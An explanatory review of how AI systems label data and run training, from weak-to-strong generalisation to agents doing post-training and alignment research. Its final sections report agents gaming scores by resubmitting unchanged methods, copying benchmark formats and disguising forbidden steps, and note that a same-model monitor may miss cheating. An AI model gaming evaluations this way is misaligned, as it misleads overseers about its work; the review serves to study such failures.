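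*Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to detect pauses in breathing with a bedside radar. The researchers recorded 35 people for one night each, and doctors labelled the pauses using standard sleep-laboratory measurements. The researchers noticed that doctors tended to mark some normal breathing as abnormal when pauses were frequent. They say the model was closer to the truth than the doctors in some of these stretches.

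The evidence is thin because it consists of an illustrated example. There is no count of how often the model was right and the doctors wrong, and no fresh scoring by experts who didn't know which answer came from the model. Only five of the 35 people had moderate or severe apnoea, so few of them would have had long stretches of frequent pauses. The main result, an F1 score of 0.80 against the doctors' labels, can't show whether the model was right when it disagreed with them, because F1 counts every disagreement as the model's mistake.

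Zhang and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They suggest that the model learned robust patterns from the data, which reduced the effect of noise in the labels. That makes sense for slips caused by tiredness. But if doctors consistently over-label when pauses are frequent, the model could identify those stretches from the radar data and should learn to over-label them too. The claim is more plausible if only some doctors did this. A blind panel could test it by reviewing all the disagreements alongside the airflow and oxygen measurements.

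### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Researchers have tested the question more directly with language models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on labels from a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they found that a model at the level of GPT-4 could learn from one at the level of GPT-2 and recover a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The measure, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, is

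performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the same strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Students can outperform their supervisors partly because pretraining has already taught them a lot about the task. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* proposes another reason, using linear regression. If the student sees only a limited number of the supervisor's labels, it doesn't have enough information to copy the supervisor exactly.

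The latest results are impressive but hard to generalise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. AI agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that gain may come from fitting the test set.

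Wen and colleagues also tried the methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they adapted one of the agents' most successful methods to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

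Students usually still fall short of models trained on correct labels, according to earlier work reviewed in *Trust Functions* (2026). They can also do worse than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens with the simplest method when conditions change between training and use. Their alternative learns how much to rely on each of several weak supervisors. It beat other methods by over 30% under changed conditions and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

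Combining supervisors, like combining human labellers, can't expose a mistake they all make. Li and Cai prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited unlabelled data can't reveal it, so a team needs some labels it can trust. The number needed to decide how much weight to give each supervisor depends mainly on the number of supervisors and how much they leave unresolved, rather than on the student's size. A small set may therefore be enough, though the proof covers only linear models.

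Trusted labels are hardest to get where a model that outperforms experts would be most useful. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had correct answers for their test cases. If no expert can judge the answers reliably, a team needs evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy that later confirms or rules out a diagnosis.

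## Can AI systems take over labelling and tuning from experts?

Trusted labels are scarce mainly because experts' time is expensive. Language models can now label text and pictures far more cheaply than experts can. AI agents, which are language models that plan work and run programs, can also choose training data and hyperparameters. Whether a team can rely on the results depends on how it checks them.

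### Three ways to get labels from a language model

The simplest way to have an AI system label cases is to show it a written rule and a case and ask for a verdict. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google did this for image ads, under a policy that restricts nudity and sexually suggestive content. Policy experts turned the policy into questions such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" They tried several versions on a small labelled set and kept the one that worked best. Engineers then used labelled examples to tune the prompt, adding a short string of numbers that means nothing to people but makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

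The policy experts didn't have to label thousands of ads, but they wrote the question, and its wording was chosen using a labelled set. Google's sample question is about a fact, not whether the ad breaks the policy. People judging meals and pets found more violations when asked about facts than when asked whether a rule was broken. Qiao and colleagues don't report whether the language model did the same.

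Running a large model on every ad would have cost too much, so the system picked about 400,000 of 400 million images for the model to label and copied those labels to near-identical images. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an older type of model, with higher precision.

A team can also save money by having a large model label some cases and training a small classifier on those labels. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM on a Budget* that active learning could cut the number of labels needed by up to 80% compared with random selection. The small model will tend to learn the large one's mistakes too.

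A second way to get labels is to include a few expert-labelled cases in the prompt. For example, ten labelled borderline posts can show how strictly a forum applies the word "insult", which a definition may leave open. A third way is to fine-tune the model on hundreds or thousands of expert labels. This takes more expert time and, unlike adding examples to the prompt, changes the model's parameters.

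### Building a classifier from a written rule

Suppose a forum bans the sale of medicines but has no labelled posts. A language model can write several hundred posts that offer pills for sale, and several hundred that come close without breaking the rule, such as questions about where to find a pharmacy. Each post's label comes from the instruction that produced it. The forum can then train a small classifier on these synthetic examples.

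Training a classifier on synthetic examples can work badly if the language model that writes them doesn't follow some instructions, or if real sellers use slang that it never writes. OpenAI's moderation classifier got worse when the company added unchecked synthetic examples to an already large labelled set. The method is more attractive when a team has hardly any labels, but the team still needs real posts, labelled by people who know the rule, to test the classifier.

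A more flexible classifier takes the policy as input each time it classifies a case. If the forum extends its ban to vitamins, a moderator edits one sentence and the new rule applies to the next post. An ordinary classifier would need new examples and retraining. However, a model able to follow a long policy costs more to run, and the text has to contain everything moderators know. If they have always tolerated members giving away unused vitamins but never wrote that down, the model may remove those posts. Changing the rule requires no new training labels, but the forum should still label some test cases under the new wording.

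### Reading social workers' notes

Fine-tuning can help when experts' judgement depends on knowledge that isn't in the written rule. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, worked with a charity that visits homeless people and helps them apply for housing. Its staff write a note after every attempted visit. To find out whether more frequent visits help, the researchers needed to know how much progress each note recorded, but there were about 40,000 notes, too many for people to read them all.

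The researchers developed a coding scheme with the charity, and master's students in social work coded a sample of notes. They used these labels to fine-tune Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model that they could run privately. The table shows the share of 2019 notes that each method put at each level of progress.

| Progress in the note | Human coders | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model |
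|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| A conversation, or help with a need | 43.1% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Plans and paperwork | 8.2% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| Milestones, such as a completed appointment | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The untuned model overstated "no progress" by 6.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed the gap to −0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The difference for milestones matters more to the charity. The untuned model found less than a quarter as many milestones as the human coders did, so a report to funders based on its labels would have left out most of the charity's successes. Chae and colleagues think the model did badly because the notes reflect the charity's own way of assessing clients, which doesn't appear in the model's training data.

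The fine-tuned model could match the totals and still mislabel individual notes. If it wrongly put 50 notes into a category and wrongly left out 50 others, the total would stay the same. The researchers therefore had people check about 1,500 notes, selecting those that the model rated as showing the most progress for each client and period. This corrects exaggerated progress, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss progress the model failed to detect.

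### Did fine-tuning match human coders?

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, tested models on a harder judgement, which was to decide whether the later of two Chinese policy directives continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one, or concerns a different policy area. Reversals can be hard to spot when the two directives are framed differently. For example, China introduced its Zero-COVID policy as epidemic control but lifted it in the language of economic growth and social stability.

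Experts labelled 1,000 pairs of directives. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 800 pairs at a time and tested it on the rest. The table gives agreement as kappa.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human coders with each other | 0.527 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, untuned, with expert labels | 0.202 |
| Best untuned model, with expert labels | 0.337 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned, with expert labels | 0.524 |

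Four much larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.26 and 0.28. Putting five labelled examples in the prompt improved their results only modestly. On this task, a few hundred expert labels helped more than a much larger model did, though newer models might do better.

The two kappas measure agreement under different rules, so the match with human coders is less impressive than it looks. The experts who labelled the 1,000 pairs were told to mark a pair as unrelated only if the subjects clearly differed. The researchers later required related directives to belong to the same programme or initiative. The two human coders applied this stricter rule to a sample of 119 pairs, and each agreed with the original labels less than half the time on whether a pair was related at all.

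The fine-tuned model therefore reproduces the old rule about as well as two people agree when applying the new, stricter one. A ministry that wanted the stricter rule would have to relabel the pairs and retrain the model. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from learning the first labellers' cutoff, which the untuned models had to guess from the prompt.

The untuned models were sensitive to errors in that prompt. One version stated that about 90% of pairs shared a topic, when the true figure was 73%. All four commercial models then classed at least 95% of pairs as related, and correcting the figure only partly solved the problem. A classifier that reads its policy at the time of use has the same weakness, because a mistaken edit to the policy takes effect immediately.

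Machine labels did not replace expert ones. When the researchers added 2,000 more pairs labelled by a fine-tuned model to the training data, kappa rose only from 0.524 to 0.529, which could be noise.

### How machine labels can change a study's conclusions

Researchers often use labels to test a claim, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how often machine labels lead to a different answer from human labels. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 language models using several prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both kinds of label.

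The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. These figures average two error rates, one for finding differences that the human labels don't show and one for missing or reversing differences that the human labels do show. Random guessing would give 62.5% if half the guesses were "no difference" and the rest were split evenly between the two directions.

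A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

A language model can be highly accurate and still create a false difference between groups. Suppose the Conservatives and Labour each have 1,000 sentences in their manifestos, 400 of them right-wing. The model misses 5% of the Conservatives' right-wing sentences and 20% of Labour's, perhaps because Labour phrases them more gently. It makes no other mistakes, so it labels 95% of all sentences correctly. But it counts 380 right-wing sentences for the Conservatives and 320 for Labour, a difference that would be statistically significant in a standard test.

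Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices explained very little of the overall variation in risk. Rewording a prompt could change the answer to a particular question, but no way of writing prompts was reliably safe. They recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

The 31% error rate is partly due to borderline results. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the conclusion. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can still be more common in one group than in others.

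### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

A team can correct the bias in such estimates without asking experts to label everything. It labels every case by machine, has experts label a random sample of the same cases, and calculates

corrected share = machine's share of all cases + average of (expert label − machine label) in the sample

Each label is 1 if the case belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. Chae and colleagues' method uses the same idea but is more complicated because it follows clients over several periods.

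Suppose the untuned model labels 50.7% of the charity's 40,000 notes as "no progress", and experts label 500 notes chosen at random. Among these 500, the model marks 55 notes as "no progress" that the experts don't, and the experts mark 20 that the model doesn't. The experts' share is therefore (55 − 20)/500 = 7 percentage points lower than the model's in the sample, so the corrected share for all the notes is 50.7% − 7 points = 43.7%.

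The 95% margin of error is about 3.3 points. If the charity used only the experts' 500 labels, the margin would be about 4.4 points. Without the model, the experts would have to read about 350 more notes, or about 850 in total, to reach 3.3 points.

The saving depends on how often the model and the experts agree. If they disagreed on 200 of the 500 notes instead of 75, the margin would grow to about 5.5 points, and the charity would be better off ignoring the model. The sample also has to be random, because if experts labelled only clearly written notes, where the model makes fewer mistakes, the correction would be too small.

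A study that compares groups needs a separate correction for each group. In the manifesto example, adding the same number of points to both parties would leave the false gap unchanged. If experts labelled 100 sentences from each party, the average corrections would be about 5% × 0.4 = 2 points for the Conservatives and 20% × 0.4 = 8 points for Labour, which would remove the false gap. But the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the study would usually miss a real gap of 5 points.

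In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction methods reduced false findings to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

Experts can get more from the same number of labels by concentrating on informative cases, provided the team records each case's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. For example, a note with a one-in-five chance counts five times. Chae and colleagues favoured notes whose true label was hard to predict and that mattered most for estimating the effect of extra visits. At moderate budgets, they matched the precision of equal-chance sampling with 25 to 31% fewer expert labels.

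The correction fixes the total but doesn't change the individual labels. That is enough for a charity reporting its overall results. A charity using the labels to decide whom to visit would need a better model or a person to check the notes, because the labels would still be wrong for clients whose progress the model missed. Any mistake the experts share also remains in the corrected total, because their labels are the reference standard.

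### Letting agents run the training

An AI agent can also take over much of the engineer's work. PostTrainBench, a public test of this ability, gives an agent a pretrained language model, one graphics processor and ten hours. The agent finds or creates training data, chooses the training objective and hyperparameters, checks the results and submits a trained model. The agent's score is that model's weighted average on six benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

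In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an agent by training it on examples of this work. They collected records of 350 complete training experiments, had the language model GLM-5.3 judge the decisions in them, and fine-tuned the same model on the parts that contained only acceptable decisions. This is supervised learning applied to training models, with a language model choosing the examples.

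| Who trained the 4-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody, beyond pretraining | 15.5 |
| Original GLM-5.3 agent | 36.6 |
| GLM-5.3 fine-tuned on whole records | 45.6 |
| GLM-5.3 fine-tuned on acceptable decisions | 48.2 |
| Best agent listed, using Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 |
| The model's own developer | 61.2 |

The best agent closed 84% of the gap between the pretrained model and the developer's finished version, and the improved GLM-5.3 closed 72%. Unlike the agents, the developer had no ten-hour limit, so the comparison doesn't show how agents would do with the developer's resources.

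GLM-5.3's gain on health questions is more convincing than its gains on writing and programming. On health questions, the model trained by the improved agent scored 50.2, while the best of the original agent's three runs scored 26.4. On writing, the improved agent's score of 49.5 falls within the original's range of 25.8 to 52.6, so the gain could be due to luck. The programming score is also doubtful because the agent's training data included material related to that benchmark.

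The benchmark's creators chose the tasks, the scoring and the time limit, so people set the goals here. GLM-5.3 judged the decisions it later learned from, so a recurring mistake that it didn't mark as bad could persist. Human reviewers checked 400 of the decision records and accepted 97.5% of the model's quality judgements, but they could see its reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree.

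Only 9% of the agents' recorded decisions concerned the training method, including hyperparameters, compared with 38% for evaluation and 27% for data preparation. Most of the agents' work, like that of human engineers, is something other than tuning hyperparameters.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more open task. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong, in smaller language models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could choose any training method and build their own data, as long as they didn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data. Most methods used the smaller model's own answers, labelled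 using simple rules, so the agents didn't need experts to write examples.

The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each fault and scored a method by the geometric mean of its improvements. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fixing one narrow version of a fault, which matters because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

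For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea, and these covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

This comparison suggests that agents can cheaply try many more methods than people can. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents are better researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one.

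In a further experiment, closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates the quality of its work. The audit also covered only the ten faults.

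The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which exploits the same noise that can make the results of a long hyperparameter search misleading. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating it failed to recognise.

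### What experts still have to provide

These systems have taken over much of the repetitive work. The table shows which parts of each task still depend on people in the projects described here.

| Task | What AI systems do | What people provide |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Label most or all of the cases | The rule, and expert labels for tuning and correction |
| Writing training examples | Produce and filter them in bulk | Limits on sources, and real cases for testing |
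| Choosing methods and hyperparameters | Try many options and keep the best | The goal, the score and the budget |
| Checking the work | Review code, decisions and suspected cheating | Hidden tests and audits of the reviewing model |

The tasks in the last column need fewer hours, but mistakes in them spread further. A policy expert who writes a misleading question can affect hundreds of thousands of labels, whereas a labeller who misreads one note affects only one. In the policy-change project, people also had to notice that the original rule was too loose. The fine-tuned model scored well against the old labels, so its score didn't reveal the problem.

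Agents also need someone to find the fault first. Chen and colleagues point out that if a fault is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for it, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimise. A charity worker who sees that the model misses a new kind of appointment can add examples of it to the test set. An agent can then search for a fix.

Experts have to repeat this work. The correction for the charity's notes applies to one model, one prompt and one period. If the supplier updates the model, or staff start writing their notes differently, the average difference between expert and machine labels may change. The charity would then need experts to label a new random sample before it could trust the total again.
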